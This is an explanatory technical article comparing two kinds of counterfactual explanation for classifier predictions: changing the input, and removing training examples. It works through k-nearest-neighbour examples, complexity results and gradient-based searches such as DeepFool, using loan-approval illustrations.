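# Explaining a classifier's prediction by removing training data or by changing the input

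## What it means to change the input or to change the training data

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or approve or refuse for a loan application. A training procedure derives the model's rule from a set of examples, each of which pairs an input with its correct class. A counterfactual explanation accounts for one prediction by naming a small change that would have reversed it. Researchers have looked for that change either in the input, keeping the model fixed, or in the training set, removing examples and retraining the model while keeping the input fixed. Barceló and Kozachinskiy (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, call these the "feature perspective" and the "data perspective".

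Let $D$ be the training set and $A$ the training procedure, which includes everything about the set-up except the data (the type of model, the optimisation method, the settings). Running $A$ on $D$ produces a model $A(D)$, whose prediction for an input $x$ is $A(D)(x)$. The prediction depends on both $x$ and $D$, so changing either may reverse it.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that refuses a loan to a person with an income of £30,000 but would have offered it at £45,000. This explains the refusal by changing the input. Changing the training data gives a second explanation. If the lender had left twelve particular past loans (an invented number) out of the training set, the resulting model would have approved the applicant at £30,000.

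Formally, the input counterfactual is the nearest input that the same model classifies differently:

$$x' = \arg\min_{z} \, d(x, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(D)(z) \neq A(D)(x)$$

Here $d$ is some measure of distance between inputs. The minimal removal set is the smallest set of training examples whose absence would have reversed the prediction:

$$S = \arg\min_{R \subseteq D} \, |R| \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(D \setminus R)(x) \neq A(D)(x)$$

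### Boundary, margin and units

Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold to choose a class. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) uses a threshold of 0.5 on the predicted probability for four of its five text datasets, and 0.25 for hate speech, where only 11% of the examples are positive. The margin is how far the score for the predicted class exceeds the score at which the prediction would switch. For example, a predicted probability of 0.62 against a threshold of 0.5 gives a margin of 0.12. For more than two classes, *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) defines the margin as the model's raw score for the correct class minus the highest raw score among the other classes, so a negative margin means the prediction is wrong.

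The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the prediction switches. An input's margin and its distance from the boundary are different quantities. If the score rises steeply with income, an applicant refused by a wide margin may still need only a few hundred pounds more income to be approved. If the score barely responds to income, an applicant refused by a narrow margin may need a very large increase. Changing the input moves the applicant across a fixed boundary, whereas retraining without some of the examples moves the boundary so that the applicant falls on the other side. Retraining may also change the decisions on other applicants.

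| | Input counterfactual | Minimal removal set |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The trained model | The input and the training procedure |
| Varied | The input | The training set, by taking examples out |
| Unit of "small" | Distance from the original input | Number of examples removed |
| Retraining | None | Needed for every candidate set that one wants to check exactly |

Measuring the size of a change to the input requires choosing a distance measure. Hamming distance counts how many features differ, so it treats a rise of £15 like a rise of £15,000. Euclidean distance adds up squared differences, so recording income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds can alter which of two changes counts as smaller. Wachter and colleagues let the choice depend on the case. Counting the training examples removed requires no such choice, but it treats a typical example and a mislabelled one equally,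 and removing twelve examples is a larger change to a dataset of two hundred than to one of twenty thousand.

A prediction can have either kind of explanation without the other. For example, a lender might have eight past loans on file, five that ended in default and three that were repaid. Its model ignores the application and refuses everyone unless repaid loans outnumber defaults. A refusal from this model has no input counterfactual, since every application gets the same answer. It does have a removal set, because removing any three of the defaults leaves two defaults and three repaid loans, and the model then approves. If the lender instead used a fixed rule that its managers wrote without looking at any data, a refusal would have input counterfactuals but no removal set.

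### Where the two ideas come from

Wachter and colleagues proposed input counterfactuals in the context of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as a way to explain automated decisions to the people affected without revealing a model's inner workings. They took the idea of a "closest possible world" from philosophical work on counterfactual statements. They also credit earlier work by David Martens and Foster Provost, who had searched for the words whose deletion from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling it "adult".

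The training-data version followed three years later, and each group named it differently. Han and Ghosh (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets*, call a set of training examples a "forcing set" if leaving it out would have changed the decision, and they look for a minimal one. Ilyas and colleagues refer to an input's "data support". Yang and colleagues use only the symbol $S_t$, which they say means the same thing as data support. They also acknowledge that Broderick, Giordano and Meager asked a closely related question in 2020, about how little data one must drop to overturn the conclusion of an economic analysis.

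Data support differs slightly from $S_t$. Ilyas and colleagues define data support as the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes models misclassify $x$ on average. This set is empty if the model already gets $x$ wrong. The other two definitions require a change that reverses the prediction, whether that prediction is right or wrong, so they also cover the applicant whom a model has refused by mistake.

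### Two meanings of "smallest"

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of minimal explanation. An explanation is cardinally minimal if no other explanation has fewer members, and subset-minimal if no proper subset of it is also an explanation. Every cardinally minimal explanation is subset-minimal, but the converse is false. The paper states this for sets of input features, but the definitions apply unchanged to sets of training examples.

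*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a toy rule with three yes-or-no features, which returns 1 if the first two are both present or if the third is. If we treat it as a loan rule, it approves anyone who has both a steady job and savings, or who has a guarantor. An applicant with none of the three can reverse a refusal with one change, by finding a guarantor. Getting both a steady job and savings would also work. Neither of those two changes would work alone, so the pair is subset-minimal, even though it is twice the size of the smallest explanation.

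For removal sets, the weaker standard is harder to verify than it looks. A set of input features that can reverse a prediction can still do so when the set is enlarged, because the added features can be left at their old values. A forcing set of training examples may not survive enlargement, although Han and Ghosh take it to be obvious that it does. In the crude lender's file, removing three defaults reverses the refusal, but removing one repaid loan as well leaves two defaults and two repaid loans, and the refusal returns. So even if restoring any one example undoes the reversal, the set may still have a redundant part, because some much smaller subset might reverse the prediction.

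Several removal sets can also tie for smallest, and several altered inputs can tie for nearest. The crude lender has ten minimal removal sets, one for each way of choosing three defaults out of five. Under the toy loan rule, an applicant with only a job has two nearest counterfactuals, one that adds savings and one that adds a guarantor. The size of the smallest removal set and the distance to the nearest counterfactual are still unique, even when more than one set or input attains them.

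Ignatiev and colleagues deal with ties among inputs by joining all the nearest counterfactuals with "or", but the resulting list can be exponentially long or even infinite. Wachter and colleagues prefer to give people several diverse counterfactuals, partly because the nearest one may involve something the person cannot change. The problem has received less attention for training data. Han and Ghosh leave uniqueness to future work, and Yang and colleagues list the lack of uniqueness as a limitation, since a person who disputes one set of examples may find that another set would have worked as well.

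### When training is random

Training a neural network on $D$ twice usually produces two different models, which means $A(D)$ is not the single model assumed so far. Training starts from random parameters and visits the examples in random order, so the two models can make different predictions for $x$. If the prediction changes after examples are removed and the network is retrained, the cause may be this randomness rather than the removal.

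One remedy is to average over training runs. Ilyas and colleagues count a removal as successful when the expected margin falls below zero, and they estimate that expectation by training several models without the removed examples. But the average margin can be negative even when most of the models keep the original prediction. For example, if nine runs give a margin of 0.1 and the tenth gives −2, the average is −0.11.

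Another remedy is to fix the randomness. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, consider any forecast $\hat f$ of the output $f$ that a model would give after training on altered data. They split its expected squared error in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

The first term shrinks as the forecast improves. The second is the variation between runs, which the training data can't explain. If the researcher fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, the second term is zero, and the question becomes how this particular model would have turned out. Removing an example then means giving it zero weight wherever it would have appeared and keeping the rest of the setup the same. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) also assumes that training is deterministic, and treats this as harmless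 because one can always fix the randomness.

The fixed-run question seems more natural for a refused applicant, because a particular model made the decision. Its weakness is that the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices, was arbitrary. Yang and colleagues warn that which examples are in the removal set may depend on the seed.

Averages can also miss an effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training as a draw from a distribution of possible models and asks how removing an example changes that whole distribution. In a small regression problem, removing one training point moved the average prediction only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs. A ranking by average effect put a different point first. A similar case for a classifier would be an applicant whom every run refused before the removal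 and six runs in ten refuse after it. A definition based on the average could well record no reversal there.

### Relabelling examples and deleting features

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, reverse the labels of some training examples instead of removing them. This should take fewer examples than removal, because each relabelled example leaves one side and joins the other. For the crude lender, relabelling two defaults as repaid changes the count from five defaults against three repaid loans to three against five, whereas removal needed three examples.

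The gap is much wider on real data. For a loan-default dataset with 21,120 training examples, their method found sets that averaged 67 examples to relabel, while the better of two removal algorithms found sets that averaged 440 examples to remove. For hate speech, the averages were 49 and 412. The smallest possible sets may be smaller than the ones these algorithms found. Ilyas and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 well-chosen training images was enough to reverse the prediction, while removal took about 200.

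The removal and relabelling counts measure different things, as Ilyas and colleagues point out. If removing a few examples is enough to change a correct prediction, the prediction needed those examples. Relabelling adds false evidence, and enough of it can overturn even a well-supported prediction. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) applies the distinction to fine-tuning a language model. It compares deleting the same 1,600 examples, doubling their weight, and rewriting their responses in either of two opposite directions, to separate which examples matter from how they matter.

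Deleting features from the example being classified changes the input and leaves the model as it was. Martens and Provost do this when they remove words from a web page. Theirs is a restricted kind of input counterfactual, because features can disappear but never take a new value. For the loan applicant, it would mean blanking the income field instead of raising the figure. Bassan and colleagues use a looser notion, the contrastive reason, which is a set of features for which at least one choice of new values reverses the prediction. They note that this coincides with the input counterfactual if distance is measured by the number of features changed. Removing the income column from every training example would instead change the training data $D$ and require retraining.

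Input counterfactuals resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, usually in a way people would not notice, so that a model gets them wrong. Wachter and colleagues regard the smallest such alteration as a counterfactual by another name. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ in their relation to the true label and in how strictly the altered input must be the closest possible to the original. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual can be classified correctly, since the model may be right to approve the applicant at £45,000. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) draws a similar parallel for training data, though for the related problem of finding which examples have the largest effect when removed, given a limit on how many can be removed.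 The minimal removal set is instead the smallest set of examples whose removal reverses the prediction.

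## A worked comparison with nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier is one of the few models for which the minimal removal set has an exact formula. To classify an input $x$, it finds the $k$ training points closest to $x$ and predicts the class that most of them belong to. With two classes and an odd $k$, the vote can't tie. The model is the stored training set, with no parameters to fit, so retraining without some examples just means deleting those points and counting the votes again.

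Barceló and Kozachinskiy describe the vote as an inflating ball centred on $x$. The predicted class is the first to have $(k+1)/2$ of its points, a majority of $k$, inside the ball. With $k = 3$, it is the first class to have two points inside.

### The size of the removal set

Call the training points of the predicted class supporters, and those of the other class opponents. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the $\frac{k+1}{2}$-th nearest opponent, and let $a$ be the number of supporters nearer to $x$ than $r$. The opponents win the race only if at most $(k-1)/2$ supporters remain inside $r$, so the removal-set size is

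$$|S| = a - \frac{k-1}{2}$$

Deleting the nearest supporters first is optimal. Deleting an opponent either leaves $r$ unchanged or pushes it outward, which can only let more supporters in. Deleting a supporter beyond $r$ has no effect on $a$, and deleting any supporter inside $r$ lowers $a$ by exactly one. This order also avoids working out $r$ in advance, because we can delete the nearest supporter, count the votes again, and repeat until the prediction changes.

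The formula assumes that no supporter ties with an opponent at distance $r$ and that the dataset contains at least $(k+1)/2$ opponents. With fewer opponents, they can never form a majority, so no removal set exists.

The smallest removal set is usually not unique. Any $(k-1)/2$ of the $a$ supporters can stay, so there are $\binom{a}{(k-1)/2}$ smallest sets. Only $k = 1$ guarantees a single set, which consists of every supporter nearer than the nearest opponent.

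### Two cases in one dimension

Take $k = 3$, a single feature, and an input at $x = 0$.

In case one, the training set has "+" points at −1 and 1 and "−" points at 20, 21 and 22. The three nearest points are −1, 1 and 20, so the prediction is "+" by two votes to one. Both supporters are nearer than the second-nearest opponent, which is at 21, so $a = 2$ and the formula gives $2 - 1 = 1$. Deleting the point at −1 leaves 1, 20 and 21 as the nearest three, and the prediction becomes "−".

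Switching the prediction by changing the input takes a much larger change. Suppose the input moves right to $z$. The second-nearest supporter is at −1, a distance of $z + 1$ away, and the second-nearest opponent is at 21, a distance of $21 - z$ away. The prediction switches when $21 - z < z + 1$, that is, when $z > 10$. At $z = 10.1$, the nearest three points are 1, 20 and 21, at distances 9.1, 9.9 and 10.9, while −1 is 11.1 away. Moving the input left never switches the prediction, because the supporters stay nearer than the opponents.

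In case two, the training set has fifty "+" points at −1 and fifty "−" points at 2. The three nearest points are all "+". All fifty supporters are nearer than the second-nearest opponent, so $a = 50$ and the formula gives $50 - 1 = 49$ deletions. After 48 deletions, two supporters remain and the vote is still two to one for "+". After 49, it is two to one for "−". But moving the input changes the prediction as soon as it passes 0.5, the midpoint between −1 and 2. At $z = 0.6$, for example, the supporters are 1.6 away and the opponents 1.4, so the prediction is "−".

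| | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for "+" | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Removal-set size | 1 | 49 |
| Input distance | just over 10 | just over 0.5 |

By removal-set size, the prediction in case one is far more fragile. By input distance, the prediction in case two is.

A simple bound explains the disagreement. Let $s$ be the distance from $x$ to the $\frac{k+1}{2}$-th nearest supporter. Moving the input by $\delta$ changes its distance to any training point by at most $\delta$, so the gap $r - s$ closes by at most $2\delta$. Reversing the prediction therefore takes a move of at least $(r - s)/2$. This gives $(21 - 1)/2 = 10$ in case one and $(2 - 1)/2 = 0.5$ in case two, which are the exact thresholds. With more features, the true distance can be larger than the bound, because there may be no direction that leads both towards the opponents and away from the supporters. The bound depends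 on how much farther away the opponents are than the supporters, while the removal formula depends on how many supporters are nearer than the opponents. Adding more points at −1 in case two would therefore increase the removal-set size indefinitely without changing the input distance. Likewise, the first 48 deletions leave the input distance at 0.5, and the 49th reduces it to zero.

The vote is a poor guide to either quantity. If case two had three supporters at −1 instead of fifty, the vote would still be unanimous, but deleting two of them would reverse it.

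### Deletions that change k

The formula holds $k$ fixed, but people often choose $k$ by cross-validation, trying many values on held-out parts of the training set and keeping the one with the fewest errors. Choosing $k$ is then part of training, so deleting a point far from $x$ can change the prediction by changing $k$. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, call this "indirect influence". They criticise an earlier method, from *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020), for treating $k$ as fixed.

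Li and colleagues ask whether deleting up to $n$ training examples could change a prediction, counting both kinds of influence. For each candidate $k$, they first compute how many of $x$'s neighbours must be deleted to change the prediction, removing points of the predicted class as above. They find this number by binary search, which works because any successful set of $i$ deletions can be enlarged by also deleting points too far away to vote. They then search for a set of deletions that reverses the prediction after $k$ is chosen again.

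On MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, Li and colleagues found that removing 180 or fewer training examples could reverse 23% of the predictions they tested. They proved that no set that small could reverse another 75%, and they could not decide the remaining 2%. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, removing 150 or fewer could reverse 64%. On a letter-recognition dataset with 26 classes, removing 190 examples, or 1% of the training set, was enough to reverse 94.4%. These rates may not carry over to clean data, because Li and colleagues had first added some corrupted examples to each training set.

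Letting $k$ vary also makes the computation much slower. With $k$ fixed, sorting the training points by distance is enough. Li and colleagues' method took 558 seconds per CIFAR-10 prediction on average, because it has to account for how deletions affect the cross-validation.

### Finding the nearest input counterfactual

Explaining a prediction by changing the input is harder, even with $k$ fixed. Barceló and Kozachinskiy showed that the difficulty depends on the distance measure. They distinguish problems solvable in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, from NP-complete ones. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for an NP-complete problem, and one exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

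With Euclidean distance, finding the nearest counterfactual takes polynomial time for every fixed odd $k$. The reason is that "$z$ is at least as near to point $u$ as to point $v$" is a linear condition on $z$:

$$(u - v)^{\top} z \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(u - v)^{\top}(u + v)$$

The algorithm considers every way the opponents could form a majority of the $k$ nearest neighbours. Each way specifies which $(k+1)/2$ opponents lie inside the ball and which supporters, at most $(k-1)/2$ of them, may also lie inside it. These choices give linear conditions that define a region with flat sides, and a standard method, convex quadratic programming, finds the point in that region closest to $x$. The algorithm returns the closest of these points across all the regions.

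Case one has nine such combinations, because there are three pairs of opponents and each pair can have either no supporter or one of the two supporters ahead of it. The best combination uses the opponents at 20 and 21, with the supporter at 1 ahead of them. The input must then be nearer to 20 and to 21 than to −1, which requires $z > 9.5$ and $z > 10$, so the threshold is again 10.

For $k = 1$, each region is a cell around one training point, containing the inputs nearer to that point than to any other training point. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) computes the smallest input change as the distance to the nearest cell of another class. For larger $k$, there is a region for each set of $k$ training points, as *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) explains. A thousand training points give up to 166 million regions for $k = 3$ and more than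 eight trillion for $k = 5$, so a polynomial-time search can still be slow. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) calls an exact search of this kind fairly efficient for $k = 1$ but intractable for larger $k$, unless one checks only nearby regions and gives up the guarantee of an exact answer.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the dependence on $k$. Barceló and Kozachinskiy proved that the Euclidean problem becomes NP-complete when $k$ is part of the input rather than fixed. They also gave evidence, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that $k$ must stay in the exponent of the running time.

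The problem is NP-complete for every odd $k$, including $k = 1$, under two other common distances. These are $\ell_1$ distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the features, and Hamming distance on yes-or-no features. The $\ell_1$ proof for $k = 1$ uses only one training example of each class. It is based on the knapsack problem, where the task is to pick items worth at least half the total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each feature corresponds to an item whose weight is how far the feature has to move and whose value is how much the move favours the other class. The benefit comes only at the end of the move, so each feature is worth moving all the way or not at all. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of features, and the problem remains hard even with a small training set.

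Finding the nearest counterfactual is hard, but finding *some* counterfactual can still be easy. For $k = 1$, any training example of the other class will do, provided no supporter is at the same point.

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) showed in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that approximation can be hard too. They considered nearest-neighbour models that take yes-or-no inputs and predict a number by averaging the neighbours' values. They scored each altered input by its prediction error plus a penalty for the size of the change. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a score within even an exponentially large factor of the best. But in their proof $k$ can grow with the size of the problem, so the result doesn't rule out good approximations for a classifier with $k = 3$.

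### How the solvers performed

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and Barceló and Kozachinskiy also tested solvers on a laptop. They tested only $k = 1$, on MNIST images and random yes-or-no data. For Hamming distance, they compared Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, with a satisfiability solver, which needs the problem translated into logical constraints. The translation uses one constraint for each pair of examples from opposite classes, so 500 examples of each class produce 250,000 constraints. Gurobi scaled much better, although it ran on eight processor threads and the other solver on one. They conclude that explanations are practical for hundreds of features and up to about a thousand training points, a small fraction of MNIST's 60,000 training images.

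For $\ell_1$ distance they used a solver by Contardo, Fukasawa and colleagues, from *Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming*. It shrinks the problem in two ways. First, once it has a counterfactual at distance $d$ from the input, whose $k$ nearest neighbours lie within $\varepsilon$ of it, the solver can discard every training point farther than $3d + \varepsilon$ from the input, since none of those could vote on a closer counterfactual. Second, it leaves out most of the supporters and solves the smaller problem. Deleting supporters cannot move the nearest counterfactual farther away, so the result is a lower bound on the true distance. If the point it finds is not a counterfactual under the full training set, the solver puts the relevant supporters back and tries again. Even with these reductions, Contardo and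 colleagues tested at most 4,000 training points, for $k$ from 5 to 35, and allowed up to an hour per run.

### What a list of neighbours explains

People often call nearest-neighbour classifiers self-explanatory because a prediction can be justified by listing the $k$ neighbours that determined it. Barceló and Kozachinskiy argue that this "data perspective" explains little when each neighbour has hundreds or thousands of features, since the reader can't tell which of them matter. They prefer a "feature perspective", and illustrate it with a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier that labels a handwritten digit as a 4. The data perspective explains this label by showing the nearest neighbour, which is another 4 made of 784 pixels. The feature perspective gives the nearest counterfactual, which changes 13 pixels of the input so that the classifier labels it a 9. The changed pixels correspond to strokes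 that distinguish the two digits.

In the two cases above each neighbour has only one feature, so the list of neighbours is easy to read, but it still leaves out most of what matters. In case two the list consists of three "+" points at −1. Deleting all three doesn't change the prediction, because 47 identical points remain. The list also doesn't show that moving the input by just over 0.5 would bring it nearer to fifty opponents than to any supporter. In case one the list contains the points at −1, 1 and 20, but the removal-set size and the input distance both depend on the opponent at 21, which is not on the list. So a list of neighbours can fail even without many features. Here it omits the supporters that would replace the deleted ones and the opponents that would change the prediction. A removal set includes those supporters without describing any features.

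The number of features is also a doubtful measure of how hard an example is to understand. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but people take it in at a glance. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), people classified photographs with the help of an AI system, and in most settings seeing three nearest neighbours helped them more than heat maps marking the important pixels. A follow-up with eleven machine-learning experts suggested the same. This evidence is indirect, because a heat map is not a counterfactual and the study measured how accurately people and the AI classified images together, not how well people understood the model. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025) likewise suggests that training examples are most useful when individual features are hard to interpret. Barceló and Kozachinskiy's objection seems strongest for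 data such as a loan file with several hundred columns, where nobody can take in a whole row at once.

Neighbours are a much weaker guide to what a trained network needed from its data. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, compared test images with training images using the output of a neural network's last layer. The label of the nearest training image matched the network's prediction for 99.8% of MNIST test images and 88.1% of CIFAR-10 test images. They then deleted between 1 and 20 nearest neighbours of each test image and retrained the network from scratch. On MNIST, the prediction changed for at most 1% of images. On CIFAR-10, it changed for about a fifth, but deleting 20 neighbours changed no more predictions than deleting one. The network's loss (a measure of its error) on the CIFAR-10 test image also fell in about 70% of cases,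 although losing supporting examples should have raised it. This suggests that much of the CIFAR-10 effect came from retraining itself. Yadav and Chaudhuri do not report how often predictions change when the network is retrained on the full training set.

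## Finding the smallest change to the input

For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the nearest counterfactual lies in one of finitely many flat-sided regions, and an exact method can search them all. A neural network usually has far too many regions to search this way, but its score is differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change to each feature would raise or lower it. Most search methods use these slopes to move the input to the decision boundary.

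### Gradient descent on the input

Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input $x'$ that minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $f$ is the model's score, $y'$ is the target score for the altered input, and $d$ is the distance from the original input $x$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much missing the target counts relative to distance.

The search starts from a random $x'$. At each step it computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the sum rises as each feature increases, and shifts every feature slightly in the direction that lowers the sum. When further steps no longer lower the sum, the method checks the score. If the score is still too far from $y'$, the method raises $\lambda$ and continues. Training a neural network works in nearly the same way, but it adjusts the weights and holds the inputs fixed. Wachter and colleagues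 use Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, and report that any optimiser able to train the model seems to work equally well.

The search can get stuck in a local minimum, where no small adjustment improves $x'$ even though a better answer exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore repeat it from several random starting points and keep the best result, and they suggest offering the others as alternative explanations. The method also needs a gradient, so it does not apply directly to a decision tree, whose score changes only in jumps.

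The squared term penalises overshooting the target as well as falling short, so $y'$ should be at the threshold or just past it. For a network that predicts diabetes risk, Wachter and colleagues aimed for a score of 0.5. One explanation was that the person would have scored 0.51 if their serum insulin level had been 154.3.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds one weight per feature, and switches class where the score crosses zero. To reach the boundary, a change $r$ must satisfy $w \cdot r = -f(x)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that $|w \cdot r| \le \|w\|\,\|r\|$, so no change shorter than $|f(x)|/\|w\|$ can reach it. A change parallel to $w$ achieves exactly that length:

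$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad \|r\| = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}$$

The input distance is therefore the margin divided by the steepness of the score.

Suppose a lender awards 6 points for each £1,000 of income, 3 for each £1,000 of savings and 2 for each year at the same address, then subtracts a constant. The lender approves anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with an income of £30,000 scores −90. The weight vector $w = (6, 3, 2)$ has length $\|w\| = \sqrt{36 + 9 + 4} = 7$, so the applicant's distance to the boundary is $90/7$, or about 12.9. The nearest counterfactual adds about £11,000 of income, £5,500 of savings and 3.7 years at the address.

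The linear case also shows why $\lambda$ has to rise. With squared Euclidean distance and $y' = 0$, the minimiser of Wachter's sum moves straight towards the boundary but covers only a fraction $\lambda\|w\|^2/(1 + \lambda\|w\|^2)$ of the distance. For the loan applicant, $\lambda = 0.01$ covers about a third of the distance, and $\lambda = 1$ leaves a score of −1.8, so the applicant is still refused. No finite $\lambda$ reaches the boundary, which is a reason to set the target $y'$ slightly past it.

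### DeepFool and curved boundaries

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the linear formula repeatedly. It replaces the score with its tangent at the current point, a linear function with the same value and slope there, and moves to where the tangent is zero. It repeats this from the new point until the prediction changes. With two classes, this is a version of Newton's method for solving equations.

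Suppose the input has a single feature, the score is $f(x) = x^2 - 4$, and the search starts at $x = 4$. The score is 12 and the slope is 8, so the first step lowers $x$ by $12/8 = 1.5$, to 2.5. The next two steps reach 2.05 and 2.0006. These points approach the boundary at 2 without crossing it, so the algorithm multiplies the total change by 1.02, which moves the input to about 1.96.

When there are more than two classes, before each jump the method divides the gap between the current class's score and each rival's by the steepness of that gap. It then jumps toward the rival with the smallest result.

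Each DeepFool jump is the shortest route to the boundary of the tangent, but the jumps together may not be the shortest route to the real boundary. For example, let the score be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 - x_1^2$, so the boundary is a parabola, and start at $(0, 2)$. The gradient there points straight up, so DeepFool moves straight down to $(0, 0)$, a distance of 2. The nearest points on the parabola are at $(\pm 1.22, 1.5)$, only 1.32 away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say the method is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, although the changes it finds in practice are very small.

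DeepFool was much faster than an earlier attack that, like Wachter's method, minimises a weighted sum. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image, while the earlier attack took over 50. On four networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepFool's changes were also between 4% and 23% smaller on average. So the earlier attack had not been finding the smallest changes, and a better method might find smaller ones than DeepFool does. Any counterfactual that a search finds therefore gives only an upper limit on the true input distance.

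### How the choice of distance changes the answer

Researchers commonly use Hamming distance (written $L_0$), the sum of absolute changes ($L_1$), Euclidean distance ($L_2$) and $L_\infty$, which is the largest change to any one feature. For the refused applicant, the four give these answers:

| Distance | Income | Savings | Years at address | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | +£15,000 | none | none | 1 |
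| $L_1$ | +£15,000 | none | none | 15 |
| $L_2$ | +£11,000 | +£5,500 | +3.7 | 12.9 |
| $L_\infty$ | +£8,200 | +£8,200 | +8.2 | 8.2 |

All four changes add 90 points, up to rounding. The $L_1$ answer changes only the feature that adds the most points per unit. The $L_\infty$ answer moves every feature equally, because once one feature has moved by 8.2, moving the others as far does not increase the distance. Under $L_0$, adding £30,000 of savings or 45 years at the address would tie with the answer shown. $L_0$ has no useful gradient, and researchers often use $L_1$ instead because it tends to leave most features unchanged. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues adapt their formula to $L_1$ by dividing the margin by the largest absolute weight, and to $L_\infty$ by dividing it by the sum of the absolute weights.

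The answer also depends on the units. With income in pounds and savings in thousands of pounds, for example, $L_1$ would recommend saving. Wachter and colleagues avoid this by dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a person's value and the median:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Suppose the median absolute deviations are £8,000 for income, £20,000 for savings and four years for time at the address. A £15,000 change in income then counts as $15/8 \approx 1.9$, and a £30,000 change in savings counts as $30/20 = 1.5$. The change in savings is the smallest because savings vary more from person to person. The weighting fails for a feature on which more than half of the people share the same value, because the median absolute deviation is then zero and the formula divides by it.

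Wachter and colleagues showed how the choice of distance affects the result, using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. For one student, with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the network predicted slightly above-average grades. They looked for the smallest change that would make the prediction exactly average. With plain Euclidean distance, this change lowered the grade average to 1.5 and the exam score to 38.4. Grade averages span a narrow range, so even a drastic change to one is small in raw units. For another student, the same distance gave an impossible grade average of −1.6. With the weighted $L_1$ distance, the change for the first student lowered the exam score to 34 and left the grade average at 3.1.

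The dataset records race as 0 or 1, but gradient descent also treated it as a number that could take any value, and returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues corrected this by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keeping the result closer to the student's original data. For both Black students in their table, that result included a change of race, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race.

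### Deleting features

Deleting part of the input is the closest counterpart to deleting training examples, because the size of the explanation is again the number of items deleted. Martens and Provost's method does this by removing words from a web page. Wachter and colleagues object that the method does not extend easily to continuous features or to adding words.

For a linear classifier that gives each word a weight, deleting the words with the largest weights first always finds the smallest deletion that changes the prediction, just as deleting the nearest supporters first does for nearest neighbours. Suppose a filter blocks pages that score above zero, and one page scores 5 and contains words with weights 4, 3, 2 and −1. Deleting the word with weight 4 leaves a score of 1, so no single deletion is enough. Deleting the word with weight 3 as well brings the score to −2, so the smallest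 deletion has two words.

Ranking words by their individual effects fails when either of two words is enough to produce the prediction. If a filter blocks any page that contains either word, and a page contains both, deleting just one has no effect. Both words would therefore score zero, although deleting the pair reverses the prediction. Training examples can hide each other's influence in the same way, as the fifty identical supporters did in the nearest-neighbour example.

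Deletion is also less clearly defined for features than for training examples. A word can simply be removed from a document, but a loan form must have some income on it, so "deleting" the income means replacing it with an uninformative value such as zero or the average. The choice of value affects the answer. For the applicant above, replacing an income of £30,000 with an average of £38,000 adds 48 points, which is not enough for approval, while replacing it with zero subtracts 180. Retraining without an example requires no substitute, although one must still decide how to treat the randomness in training.

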